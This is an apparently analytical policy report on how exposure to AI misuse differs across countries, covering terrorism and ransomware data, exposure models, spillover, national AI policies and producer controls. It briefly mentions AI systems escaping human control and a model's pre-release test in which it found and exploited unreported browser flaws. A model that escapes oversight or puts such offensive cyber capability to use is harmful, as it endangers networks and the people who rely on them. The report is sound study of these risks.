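States can agree that al-Qaeda and Islamic State are malicious, and the UN Security Council keeps a sanctions list of both groups' members and affiliates. They disagree more about other groups. The Chinese operation in Syria was trying to recruit informants close to Uyghur fighters whom China designates as terrorists, but those fighters had joined the new Syrian army. China could call the operation counter-terrorism, but the operation also tracked exiled Uyghur journalists and looked for people it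 could pressure through their relatives in Xinjiang.

A rule against "non-state" misuse would avoid the argument over lists by leaving governments out, but it would also create a loophole for contractors. The consultant in Bamako was apparently a private individual, and ANSE could make him a state actor by saying he worked for it.

The alternative is to define misuse by conduct, for example as surveillance of a whole population without independent approval. This would cover Lakana 360 regardless of who built it. But it might also cover ICE's purchases of location data, and a government that relies on such a tool has a strong reason to insist on an exception for national security. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data already exempts intelligence and law enforcement from its restrictions. If every state made the same exception, the definition would again cover only non-state actors.

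Governments may still find it worthwhile to agree only on stopping terrorists from misusing AI, but that would not protect Malians whose own government is listening to their calls. At present, the rule that most clearly forbids this surveillance is the usage policy of a foreign company, Anthropic, and the most it could do to enforce that policy was close one account.

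## Why are some countries likelier targets than others?

A country's exposure is the loss it can expect from misuse over a given period. The formula that Kempkey and colleagues use for expected harm has no term for who suffers it. Adding the share of attempts aimed at one country gives that country's exposure:

$$E_i = N \times s_i \times p_i \times L_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts worldwide in a year, $s_i$ is the share aimed at country $i$, $p_i$ is the chance that an attempt gets past that country's defences, and $L_i$ is the average loss when one does.

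In an invented example, there are 20 attempts a year. Country A is rich and has many enemies, so it draws 30 per cent of the attempts, or six a year. One in ten succeeds, and each success costs $500 million, so A expects to lose $300 million a year. Country B draws only 2 per cent, or two attempts every five years. Because its defences are weaker, 30 per cent of those succeed, but each success costs $100 million, so B expects to lose $12 million a year.

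If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the success rates, A's expected loss rises to $1.2 billion and B's to $48 million. A still expects to lose 25 times as much as B, but the gap between them quadruples, from $288 million to about $1.15 billion.

These totals make B look safe, which may be misleading. If A's economy produces $20 trillion a year and B's produces $20 billion, A's original loss is 0.0015 per cent of its output, while B's is 0.06 per cent, a share 40 times as large.

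AI may also affect countries unequally. Well-defended countries have the most protection to lose, as do companies that install security updates promptly. Each country's share of attacks could also change. Countries whose languages have few speakers have had some protection from fraud because few foreign criminals can write a convincing message in, say, Finnish, but a model that writes good Finnish removes that protection.

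### Where terrorists kill

Terrorists killed 5,582 people in 2,944 attacks in 2025, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026*. Just under 70 per cent of the deaths were in Pakistan, Burkina Faso, Nigeria, Niger and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Only 1 per cent were outside countries affected by conflict. Whether a country already has an armed conflict is therefore the best predictor of its share of deaths from ordinary terrorism.

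Governments can help create these conflicts. The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that 71 per cent of recruits to violent extremist groups in sub-Saharan Africa said abuses by state security forces finally made them join. Weak states also struggle to control their territory, especially near borders, where fighters can escape into the next country. About 41 per cent of attacks happen within 50 kilometres of an international border. A study by the political scientist James Piazza, cited by Kempkey and colleagues, found that chronically failing states were more likely both to host groups that attack abroad and to suffer such attacks themselves.

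Countries with similar death tolls can differ widely in how many attacks they suffer and how deadly each attack is. Pakistan had 1,045 attacks, 35 per cent of the world total, and 1,139 deaths, or about one per attack. Burkina Faso had 846 deaths at an average of 14.3 per attack, which implies about 59 attacks. Most of the dead there were soldiers and police, many of them killed when jihadists overran their bases. If AI helped attackers carry out ten more attacks of average deadliness in each country, far more people would die in Burkina Faso than in Pakistan.

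In the West, terrorism deaths rose by 280 per cent in 2025, but only to 57. The United States had 28 of them, half from a single vehicle attack in New Orleans. With totals this small, one attack can move a country well up the rankings. Australia rose 14 places after two gunmen killed 15 people at Bondi Beach.

Between 2022 and 2025, security services foiled 97 per cent of known terrorist plots that involved a minor, compared with 68 per cent of those that involved only adults. The Institute for Economics & Peace says plots involving young people are less well planned. Better advice from a chatbot could therefore make some of them more dangerous, although it would not help a teenager who tells a friend or an informant about the plot. The true success rates are uncertain because nobody counts abandoned plots.

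The index records recent violence, so it is only a rough guide to future exposure. The Institute for Economics & Peace scores countries on deaths, incidents, hostages and injuries, weighted over five years. The score leaves out economic losses, which are becoming more important in the Sahel. A falling death toll can also hide a stronger insurgency. Deaths in Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger fell in 2025 partly because jihadists had turned to blockading cities and cutting supply routes, and were trying to win over civilians in territory they had taken.

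### Why foreigners become targets

The number of wars does not fully explain transnational terrorism, in which the attackers, victims or location involve more than one country. An attack by Colombians on an American company in Bogotá would be one example.

Democracies suffer more transnational attacks than other states, and many researchers have blamed features of democracy. Civil liberties let plotters organise, a free press gives them publicity, and courts and legislatures limit what the police can do. Savun and Phillips (2009), in *Democracy, Foreign Policy, and Terrorism*, point out that these features should help domestic terrorists too. They examined 10,900 domestic incidents between 1998 and 2004 and found that democracies had neither more nor fewer than other states.

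One explanation is that democracies attract foreign attackers because they tend to be more active abroad, which creates enemies. Researchers tested this with data on transnational attacks from 1968 to 2001, covering 163 countries in most of the analysis. Before accounting for foreign policy, they found that democracies had a 68 per cent higher rate of attacks than other states. They then added three measures of activity abroad. A military alliance with the United States was associated with a 179 per cent higher rate, a foreign policy crisis in the previous three years with a 30 per cent higher rate, and each additional intervention in another country's civil war with a 35 per cent higher rate. With these measures included, the effect of democracy shrank and, on two of three definitions, was no longer statistically significant.

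The effects multiply in the model, so a US ally with a recent crisis and one intervention would have about 4.9 times the rate of an otherwise similar country with none of these ($2.79 \times 1.30 \times 1.35 \approx 4.9$).

Savun and Phillips based their figure for alliances on where attacks happened, so a bomb at an American consulate in Turkey counts as an attack in Turkey. Some of the extra attacks on allies' soil were therefore attacks on Americans. An ally that left the alliance but kept its American embassies and companies might gain less safety than the figure suggests. The data also end in 2001, before the US-led invasion of Iraq and the rise of Islamic State.

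Censorship could also distort the comparison. If dictatorships hide attacks, democracies will appear to suffer more by comparison than they really do. The domestic data have the same problem, so if both report equal numbers of incidents, democracies may actually have fewer.

According to another line of research, having a particular enemy matters more than a general tendency to make enemies abroad. *Games Rivals Play* (Findley, Piazza and Young, 2012) studied pairs of states, treating attacks from the first on the second separately from attacks in the other direction, and found that rivalry between two states reliably predicted transnational terrorism between them. Its main example was India and Pakistan. The two explanations are compatible, since an intervention abroad can start a rivalry, but the rivalry explanation implies that a quiet country with one hostile neighbour may be in more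 danger than its foreign policy suggests.

Wealth matters too. In *Kto Kogo?*, Krueger and Laitin (2010) studied 781 attacks from 1997 to 2003 that the US State Department had judged significant. They found that the attackers tended to come from countries with few civil liberties, whether rich or poor, while the targets tended to belong to richer countries.

In 87 per cent of cases, the attackers struck in the country they came from. But in nearly half of all cases, the main victims were foreigners in the country where the attack took place. A rich country is therefore exposed wherever its citizens work, and its border police can do little about it.

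Still, rich democracies generally avoided high levels of chronic terrorism between 1968 and 1997, according to Chenoweth's *Terrorism and Democracy* (2013). The exceptions included those that intervened militarily or occupied territory abroad, which fits the argument about foreign policy.

The rankings behind all this research depend heavily on counting rules. India had the most international attacks in Krueger and Laitin's data, but 90 per cent of these were part of the insurgency in Jammu and Kashmir. Counting them as international implies that the attackers came from Pakistan, and another leading database mostly treated them as domestic. The correlation between the two databases' country totals was only 0.52 (1 would mean perfect agreement), but it rose to 0.90 when Krueger and Laitin left India out. They also noticed that the State Department carefully recorded attacks by Colombian rebels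 but rarely counted raids across West African borders. If it had treated both alike, West Africa would have looked much more dangerous.

### Whom hackers choose

Criminal hackers choose victims more for their wealth than for their politics. Security companies count the victims that ransomware gangs name on the gangs' own websites, and usually find that about half are in the United States, roughly twice the American share of the world economy. American firms can pay large ransoms, many have insurance, and nearly all depend on computers. Attackers also consider their own safety. Many gangs are Russian-speaking and avoid victims in Russia and neighbouring countries, where the police might otherwise investigate them.

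Gangs mainly name victims who have not paid, so a country whose firms pay quickly will look safer than it is. Reporting rates create a similar problem. If two countries each suffer 100 attacks, and victims report 50 in one and 5 in the other, the first will appear to have ten times as much crime. Poor countries with few security companies and no duty to report attacks probably look safer in the statistics than they are.

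A country that draws few attacks can still suffer badly from one. In 2022 the ransomware gang Conti attacked Costa Rica's government, which had to shut down tax and customs systems and declared a national emergency. A larger state would have had more staff and spare systems to keep trade moving.

State-backed hackers' targets are closer to what the research on rivalries would predict. The Russian-speaking espionage group that used AI at every stage of its work concentrated on Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and France blamed Iran for the attacks on its refrigerators. Ukraine, Israel, Taiwan and the United States usually rank high in counts of state-backed intrusions. But most of these counts come from American companies, which see mainly their own customers' networks and so are less likely to detect an intrusion in China or Russia. Western spy agencies also rarely announce their successes.

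When a repressive government uses AI against its own people, the victims are those who live under it, regardless of the country's wealth or foreign policy. Malians, for example, are exposed to Lakana 360 because they live in Mali. The harm to them would hardly appear in a national total of financial losses.

### Displacement

A country can reduce attacks by strengthening its defences, but some attackers may target other countries instead, which economists call displacement. Todd Sandler and Harvey Lapan analysed this in 1988 with a model in which terrorists choose between countries according to the chance of success and how much they would value it.

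Suppose a group values a successful attack at 100 in country A and 60 in country B (invented figures), and its chance of success is 30 per cent in A and 40 per cent in B. An attempt is worth 30 to the group in A and 24 in B, so it attacks A. If better security cuts the chance in A to 20 per cent, an attempt there is worth only 20, and the group attacks B instead. The attack is now more likely to succeed than it was before A improved its security, because B is an easier target.

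If B then cuts the chance of success there to 30 per cent, an attempt in B is worth 18, and the group goes back to A, where its chance is now only 20 per cent. The overall chance of success falls only after both countries improve their defences, and A is still the target. If both made attacks hard enough, the group might give up.

Governments that act alone have reason to ignore the harm their defences shift to other countries. In Sandler and Lapan's analysis, they can therefore spend too much on defences that mostly divert attacks. But they can also spend too little if an attack on their soil would mainly hurt foreigners, such as tourists or embassy staff.

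Savun and Phillips offer a version of this argument to explain why US allies suffer so many attacks. The United States is far from most hostile groups and spends heavily on security, so groups may find it easier to attack allies with weaker defences. They cite the 2004 Madrid train bombings as an example. Their statistics show that allies had more attacks, but not that any group chose an ally because the United States had become too difficult to attack.

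A change in attacks after a security improvement does not prove that the improvement pushed attackers towards other targets. In *The Strategic Calculus of Terrorism*, Clauset, Heger and colleagues (2010) use the Israeli-Palestinian conflict to argue that competition between groups, public opinion and political events can also affect whether groups turn to terrorism. They studied how groups choose their methods, but the same factors could affect where a group attacks.

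Many armed groups cannot move far. An insurgent in north-east Nigeria who finds an army base too well guarded may raid a village or cross into Niger, but he will not start a campaign in Norway. Ransomware gangs can switch countries much more easily, because they can reach a server in Oslo as easily as one in Ohio. Displacement should therefore be strongest for cybercrime.

AI could at first strengthen and then weaken displacement, where attackers move from a well-defended target to an easier one. If an AI agent can quickly find another victim, a gang loses little by giving up on a difficult one. But displacement depends on attackers having limited time and staff. A gang whose agents can attack every vulnerable company at once doesn't have to choose among them, so a company that fixes its systems protects itself without diverting attacks to others.

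### Spillover harm

A country that nobody wants to attack can still suffer when an attack on another country spreads. This is spillover harm, and it adds a second term to the country's exposure. In simplified form,

$$E_i = N s_i p_i L_i + \sum_{j \neq i} N s_j p_j \, q_{ji} H_i$$

where $q_{ji}$ is the chance that a successful attack on country $j$ spreads to country $i$, and $H_i$ is the loss in country $i$ if it does. The second term adds up this risk over all other countries.

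The first example can be extended to include a country C, which attackers never target. Country A suffers 0.6 successful attacks a year. If each had a 5 per cent chance of spreading to C, and C lost $1 billion whenever one did (these figures are also invented), C would expect to lose $30 million a year. That is more than twice B's expected loss of $12 million, even though attackers sometimes target B.

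Something close to this happened in June 2017, when hackers whom the United States and its allies identified as Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a destructive program disguised as ransomware. They aimed it at Ukraine, where it first reached victims through widely used accounting software. It then spread automatically through company networks and out of the country, and it hit even Rosneft, the Russian state oil company. Most of the infected machines were in Ukraine, but some of the largest known losses were elsewhere. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million, and the American drug maker Merck lost several times that. The White House put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion.

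The hackers did not need AI for any of this. AI could let more groups build self-spreading programs, including groups with less skill than a military unit and less ability to control them. The damage to Rosneft may make a government more careful about releasing another such program, but a group with no companies or territory to protect would have less reason to hold back.

Once such a program is loose, defences and recovery matter more than foreign policy. A security update released that March blocked one of the ways NotPetya spread, but not all of them, for companies that had installed it. Maersk had to rebuild much of its network, and could do so quickly partly because one copy of some essential data survived in its Ghana office, which a power cut had taken offline. Few organisations can count on such luck, and a small country's only port or hospital network may have neither backup copies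 nor specialists to call.

Compensation also varies. Merck's insurers refused to pay, arguing that NotPetya was an act of war. Merck sued, won in court and later settled. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) argues that victims of cross-border AI harms will face uncertainty about which country's courts and laws apply, and that legal and insurance systems differ widely between countries. A company in a country with weak courts and little insurance could suffer the same damage as Merck and recover nothing.

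A contagious pathogen could make the attacker's choice of country almost irrelevant. If an infection would eventually reach nearly everyone, $q_{ji}$ is close to one for every country, and differences in exposure come mainly from $H_i$. The size of $H_i$ depends on how soon doctors notice the disease, whether they can isolate patients, and whether the country can get vaccines. An attacker in London with a grievance against Britain could therefore cause more deaths in a country he had never thought about than in Britain.

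The natural Ebola epidemic in West Africa in 2014 shows how much the response to an outbreak can matter. An infected traveller brought the virus from Liberia to Lagos, a city of well over ten million people. Nigerian health workers traced his contacts with staff and systems from the country's polio campaign, and held the outbreak to 20 cases and eight deaths. Liberia had more than 10,000 cases and nearly 5,000 deaths. The comparison is imperfect because Nigeria had to stop only one chain of infection, in a place with more doctors, while Liberia faced many chains at once.

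Money does not guarantee a good response. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first in the world for epidemic preparedness, but more than a million Americans then died of Covid-19.

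## Do governments' worries match their exposure?

In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, the United States, Britain, China, the European Union, India, Saudi Arabia and Nigeria signed a joint declaration on AI. They warned of deliberate misuse of the most capable models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The seven differ widely in their exposure (the loss each can expect from misuse), and their policies have since diverged. Those that lose the most people to terrorism have mostly not wanted the tightest limits on AI.

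Signing a declaration takes little effort, so laws, budgets and new institutions are better evidence of how much a government worries. But a worried government may still do little because it lacks money or dislikes the remedies other countries propose.

### The United States

Few people die from terrorism in the United States, but ransomware gangs and foreign spies attack American networks more than almost any others. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House accepted that frontier models might help people carry out cyberattacks or develop weapons capable of mass killing. It told a government testing centre to evaluate models for these dangers, and said federally funded laboratories should buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. The plan also promoted open-weight models and exports of American AI.

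President Trump revoked his predecessor's order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, but in June 2026 his administration put temporary export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5. The White House therefore acts against misuse, mostly through testing, export policy and controls on materials, but has resisted general legal duties for AI companies.

Many in Congress want more. Senator Maggie Hassan, the Democrat who requested the Accountability Office's test of four chatbots, will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). She wants companies to strengthen safeguards before releasing a model, update those safeguards regularly and report illegal activity to the police, IBTimes UK reports. The White House does not appear to have responded publicly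 to the test.

Republicans in Congress are worried too. In a letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), August Pfluger, who chairs its counterterrorism subcommittee, asked the Government Accountability Office how AI had changed what terrorists can do. He wrote that the challenges of countering such threats "are not well understood". In February 2025 he had introduced a bill requiring the Department of Homeland Security to assess terrorist groups' use of generative AI every year. According to Nextgov's *Lawmaker calls for GAO review of threat actors weaponizing AI* (2026), the House passed the bill in November 2025, but the Senate had not voted on it by March 2026.

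Pfluger's bill would put a duty on a government department, whereas Hassan's proposals would put duties on companies, which the White House has been most reluctant to do. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, as FedScoop notes, but the president can veto a bill, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has probably gone furthest in building institutions to study misuse. In his October 2026 speech, the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre that combines expertise from the AI Security Institute, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. It is MI5's third such centre, after those for terrorism and state threats, according to UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK*, which relays a Politico report. The centre is meant to stop agencies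 from giving ministers conflicting assessments, but ministers will still decide how to respond.

CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) quotes McCallum as saying that the centre's assessments "separate the bluster from the realities". He was more tentative in a speech a year earlier, covered by The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025). He said then that MI5 needed to "scope out" future risks from AI systems that might escape human control, and stressed that he was not forecasting film plots.

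Most of Britain's recorded exposure comes from hostile states. MI5's caseload of state threats has quadrupled in a decade, and Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026) lists sabotage, attempted assassination, cyberattacks and arson among the plots. Police made more than 50 arrests in the past year over Iran-linked operations. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre attributes three-quarters of cyberattacks on British infrastructure to hostile states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. His agency says attackers will probably use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old equipment across essential services.

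McCallum nevertheless gave most weight to bioweapons. His warning may be sound, but MI5 also benefits when the public takes threats seriously, because that helps it get money and powers. An assessment centre can correct outsiders' exaggerated claims but may find it harder to contradict its own director.

Ministers have heard similar warnings in private. *الاستخبارات البريطانية*, the Saudi newspaper Okaz's summary of a report in The Times, describes a cabinet briefing in which McCallum called AI the most important thing for ministers to think about. One minister compared the moment to the early stages of Covid-19 and the 2008 financial crisis, when governments saw warning signs and did too little. Government testers had found 407 security flaws in nine public bodies over the summer. One flaw would have let an attacker alter the code behind a major digital service.

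The government plans to seek agreement on a "global code" for AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in 2027. At home, it has mostly done testing and assessment. The governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the companies that make the most powerful models, but has yet to pass them.

### China

Terrorist attacks inside China are now rare by official count, although the government controls what the press reports. Chinese citizens abroad are more exposed. In Pakistan, for example, militants have repeatedly killed Chinese engineers and other workers.

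Chinese officials have still described the danger from terrorists in detail. The government's 2025 AI safety framework lists the loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons as a risk. China Daily, a state newspaper, quotes its warning that terrorists could use AI to "design, manufacture, synthesize and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge.

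China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wrote the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the direction of the country's internet regulator. The committee warns that AI lets attackers carry out complex intrusions by giving instructions in ordinary language, and that uneven AI development around the world could upset the balance of cyber power between countries. It also admits that people can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards of open models, and that developers cannot repair every copy.

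This is close to the American and British case against publishing the weights of dangerous models, but Chinese companies are among the main publishers of weights. TC260 also criticises closed models, because outsiders cannot easily audit them or adjust their rules. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that Chinese developers promote open weights partly because defenders can inspect and modify the models for security work. This does help defenders, but not hospitals or schools that have no security team.

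The framework is guidance meant to serve several aims at once. One sentence gives development and security equal weight, then calls innovation the first priority. The framework also lists other countries' export controls as a security risk, because they could cut China off from chips and software. American officials defend some of the same controls as a way to limit the spread of dangerous capabilities.

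Beijing prefers to address AI governance through the United Nations. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quotes Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, as saying, "No single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own". China and the United States have also begun their own dialogue.

### The European Union

The European Union has relatively few frontier developers, but it places the most detailed duties on those that sell there. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the serious risks of their most capable models. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers one way to comply. Companies that sign it must examine four risks in every such model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with large cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. They must also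 protect the model's weights from theft and report serious incidents.

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

The emphasis on cyberattacks fits Europe's exposure. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, cite 11,079 incidents that the EU's cybersecurity agency recorded between July 2023 and June 2024. About a fifth mainly affected public administration, and 322, or 3 per cent, affected several member states at once. The agency counted attacks whether or not they involved AI. The emphasis on weapons is based less on recorded events, since the EU has suffered no mass-casualty biological or chemical attack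 in recent decades. A request for help with an ordinary bomb fits none of the four named risks, but companies must also look for other serious dangers.

### Heavily attacked states that want more access

Saudi Arabia has more experience of sabotage than most countries. In 2012 hackers wiped data from about 30,000 computers at its national oil company, and in 2017 malware interfered with the safety system of a petrochemical plant. Drones and missiles struck two major oil sites in 2019 and briefly cut the country's output by about half. The Houthis claimed that attack, while Saudi Arabia and the United States blamed Iran.

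The Saudi ambassador, Abdulaziz Alwasil, co-chaired a United Nations session on terrorists' use of new technology, where he warned that terrorist groups were getting better at using AI for recruitment, fundraising and planning. According to The Media Line, he mentioned the Houthis and al-Qaeda in Yemen, which have sought drones and other modern equipment. He asked for cooperation, shared expertise and more investment in the skills and institutions that countries need to respond. Saudi Arabia is also spending heavily on data centres and has pressed Washington for advanced American chips. Its government evidently sees the danger as a reason to seek help, and sees no conflict between that danger and acquiring more AI.

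India has long worried about terrorists getting advanced weapons. Since 2002 it has sponsored a UN resolution on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, and in 2022 it hosted the Security Council's counter-terrorism committee for a meeting on drones, social media and new payment methods. In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir.

India's AI policy, however, is permissive. In the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), the electronics ministry favoured responsible innovation over cautionary restraint, all else being equal, and saw no need yet for a separate AI law. The government subsidises access to tens of thousands of AI chips. Its binding rules focus on deepfakes, which affect far more Indians each day than AI-assisted terrorism does.

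The most direct evidence of terrorists using AI comes from Nigeria, if the former Boko Haram members told the truth. The country is also among those where terrorists kill the most people. Yet three of the five pillars of its national AI strategy concern infrastructure, talent and wider use, and the other two concern ethics and governance.

In September 2025 the Nigerian government launched N-ATLAS, a model for Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian English that a local company built on Meta's open-weight Llama. If developers stopped publishing model weights, Nigeria would lose a cheap way to get AI in its own languages. Tighter checks on users of hosted models could also shut out many honest Nigerians, whereas Boko Haram's foreign trainers bought subscriptions for its fighters.

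The evidence on armed groups' use of AI in the Sahel is mixed. Kiria Borak, a security analyst, told The Media Line that AI-made extremist propaganda was already common in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, and that people there had been taught less about manipulated material than Europeans or Americans. The Timbuktu Institute's findings on jihadists in Mali were less alarming.

Mali also shows why a government's worries can be a poor guide to its people's exposure. Malians face a risk from Lakana 360, the phone-monitoring system, but the officials who could complain about it internationally belong to the government responsible. Even a careful count of official statements would not include this danger.

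### Five explanations

No published study appears to measure directly whether governments worry more about AI misuse when their countries are more exposed to it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) come fairly close in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over several rounds, letting them see each other's reasons and change their ratings. The experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, but held developers and governments most responsible for reducing the risks. Saeri and colleagues conclude that incentives are misaligned, because those best placed to act are not those who suffer most.

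They compared kinds of people and organisations rather than countries, so their results cannot show whether the same mismatch exists between states that make AI and states that suffer from its misuse.

Seven governments are also too few to separate five explanations statistically. The United States is powerful, often attacked, good at testing models and home to the largest AI producers, so it is impossible to tell from its policy alone which of these matters. Cases where the explanations make different predictions are more informative.

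Exposure helps explain which threats each government emphasizes. Britain and the EU stress cyberattacks, which they suffer constantly, and Saudi Arabia stresses drones and threats from Yemen. But exposure alone doesn't explain policy. Nigeria is not demanding strict limits on AI despite its high exposure, and China talks about terrorists more than its exposure would suggest. Exposure also doesn't explain why bioweapons worry the British government more than the Nigerian government, since a pandemic would probably hurt countries with weak health services most.

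**Power.** Matthew Kroenig, an American political scientist, studied why some states help others get nuclear weapons while others try to stop them. In *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), he argues that the spread of these weapons does the most harm to states that can project force, meaning those able to fight a ground war on the territory of the country acquiring them. Once that country has a bomb, they can no longer safely threaten or invade it. A state that could never have invaded loses much less, and may gain if the bomb constrains a shared enemy. One of his cases is the help China gave Pakistan, both rivals of India.

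His argument has a clear parallel in Yemen, where the Houthis have used missiles and drones against ships in the Red Sea, making it more dangerous and expensive for the American and British navies to operate there. If AI helped such groups build better guidance systems, the United States could lose military freedom even if nobody attacked an American city. That risk explains American concern better than the country's few terrorism deaths do. It also fits the concern of Britain, and of Saudi Arabia, which intervened in Yemen in 2015.

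China is harder to reconcile with Kroenig's argument. Its armed forces are strong and growing, so it should want to keep dangerous tools scarce, yet its companies give capable models away. A government can choose who gets its nuclear help, as China did with Pakistan, whose bomb constrained India. Free Chinese models might likewise constrain the United States more than China, but anyone can download open weights, including the militants who attack Chinese workers in Pakistan. The White House also promotes open-weight models, which is not what we would expect from the strongest military power if Kroenig is right.

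His theory works best for weapons that deter or hurt an army. A stolen customer database does neither, so the theory explains little about ordinary cybercrime, the most common kind of misuse.

Countries that make AI earn money and influence from its spread, while countries that import it can regulate foreign companies with less harm to their own. This explains the EU's detailed rules and the White House's dislike of them. It also fits China, where the companies that publish model weights are part of a national plan to catch up. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers see Beijing weighing the security risks of open models against that plan, and that analysts think tighter rules may be imminent as Chinese models approach the frontier. Restricting its most capable open models would put security ahead of a successful export.

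India and Nigeria are evidence against a simple version of this explanation, because both favour wide access though neither earns much from frontier models. They hope to profit from using AI, but that is a different interest. The American export controls on Mythos 5 are also evidence against the simple version, since they restricted the sale of an American company's product.

A government that cannot test an AI model may not know what to fear from it. Britain's AI Security Institute can run a model through a simulated attack, and MI5 can compare the result with real plots. Few poor countries can do either, which may help explain why British officials discuss the danger in much more detail than Nigerian ones.

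Concern may also lead to assessment, because governments that are already worried pay for the institutes. Better assessment can also reduce concern by showing that a threat is hype. India is the strongest counterexample. It has large intelligence services, nuclear and biological laboratories, and many AI researchers, so ignorance is an unlikely reason for its light rules. Saudi Arabia raised concerns despite having no comparable record of testing frontier models.

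**Rival priorities.** A government can take misuse seriously and still oppose a limit on AI because the limit would cost more than it saved. In simplified form, country $i$ gains from a limit if

$$r_i E_i > C_i$$

where $E_i$ is its exposure, $r_i$ is the share of that loss the limit would prevent, and $C_i$ is what the country would give up, such as cheaper medical advice or new businesses.

In the earlier invented example, AI raised the expected loss to $1.2 billion a year in rich country A and $48 million in poor country B. Suppose a limit on AI would prevent 5 per cent of each country's loss but cost A $20 million and B $10 million in lost benefits. A would save $60 million and so gain overall. B would save only $2.4 million, so it would be right to object, even though it is far more exposed than A relative to the size of its economy. B should support the limit only if it prevented more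 than about a fifth of B's loss.

For Nigeria, $r$ may be small, because Boko Haram could turn to older open models whatever producers did with their newest ones. $C$ may be large for a country with too few doctors and teachers. These two factors explain the positions of India and Nigeria better than exposure, power or profit does, and they also explain why Saudi Arabia asked for expertise rather than limits. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also list differences in development, governance capacity and priorities among the obstacles to cooperation. They wrote for a Chinese-led body, and their objections to export controls are close to Beijing's.

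Rival priorities explain the differences among rich countries less well. The EU, Britain and the United States all want economic growth from AI, but their rules differ a great deal. Where AI producers are based and how each government generally views regulation probably matter more. The explanation is also easy to overuse, because almost any decision not to act can be attributed to some other priority. It would be more convincing if a government that resisted costly limits readily accepted cheap ones, such as screening orders of synthetic DNA.

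The cases suggest that exposure and military power mostly influence which dangers a government talks about, while profit and competing priorities influence which limits it will accept. Counting only their warnings would therefore overstate how much governments agree.

### What the public thinks

Public opinion can be at odds with government policy. Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries for *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). In the median country, 34 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50 per cent, and lowest in South Korea, at 16 per cent. The American public was among the most uneasy surveyed, while its government was removing rules. South Korea's figure came before the ARTEX thefts of 2026, so its people may be more worried now.

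Trust in government may explain some of the gap. In the same survey, 89 per cent of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI well, compared with 44 per cent of Americans. Indians who worry about AI may therefore feel less need to demand new rules.

*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. In emerging economies 57 per cent were willing to trust AI, compared with 39 per cent in advanced ones. This fits with poorer countries' governments being more interested in access to AI. But the survey was online, and where many people lack internet access, online surveys tend to over-represent educated city-dwellers. Farmers in north-east Nigeria, for example, are much less likely than they are to have answered, despite facing a much higher risk of encountering Boko Haram.

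None of these questions measured fear of misuse by terrorists, criminals or governments. Someone can worry about AI because of jobs, schoolwork or fake videos without having thought about weapons. Pew asked separately about global threats in 2025, and in the median country roughly seven in ten people called terrorism a major one. To compare public worry with exposure, researchers would have to ask people in many countries about AI-assisted attacks and about surveillance by their own government. In the countries where surveillance is worst, people might not dare to answer honestly.

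## What can producers do while they still host the model?

Governments disagree about how far to limit AI, so the companies that run the models make most of the daily decisions about who can use them. A producer that hosts its model can see what users ask, refuse requests and close accounts. But closing an account does not undo what its owner has already learned or built. When Anthropic banned the consultant behind Mali's phone-monitoring system, the system kept running. The rocket cell in Yemen lost its accounts too, but Anthropic has evidence that it had already built a flight-simulation toolkit that works offline.

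A diffusion control limits who can obtain a harmful AI capability before anyone misuses it. Some of a producer's controls take effect before a user signs up, and others while the user is typing.

### Testing before release

A producer can't restrict a capability it doesn't know about, so OpenAI tests its models against thresholds it sets in advance. In cybersecurity, a model counts as "Critical" if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them. It also counts if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

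OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company decided that GPT-6 Astra had crossed this threshold. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious browser flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In further tests led by experts, it broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

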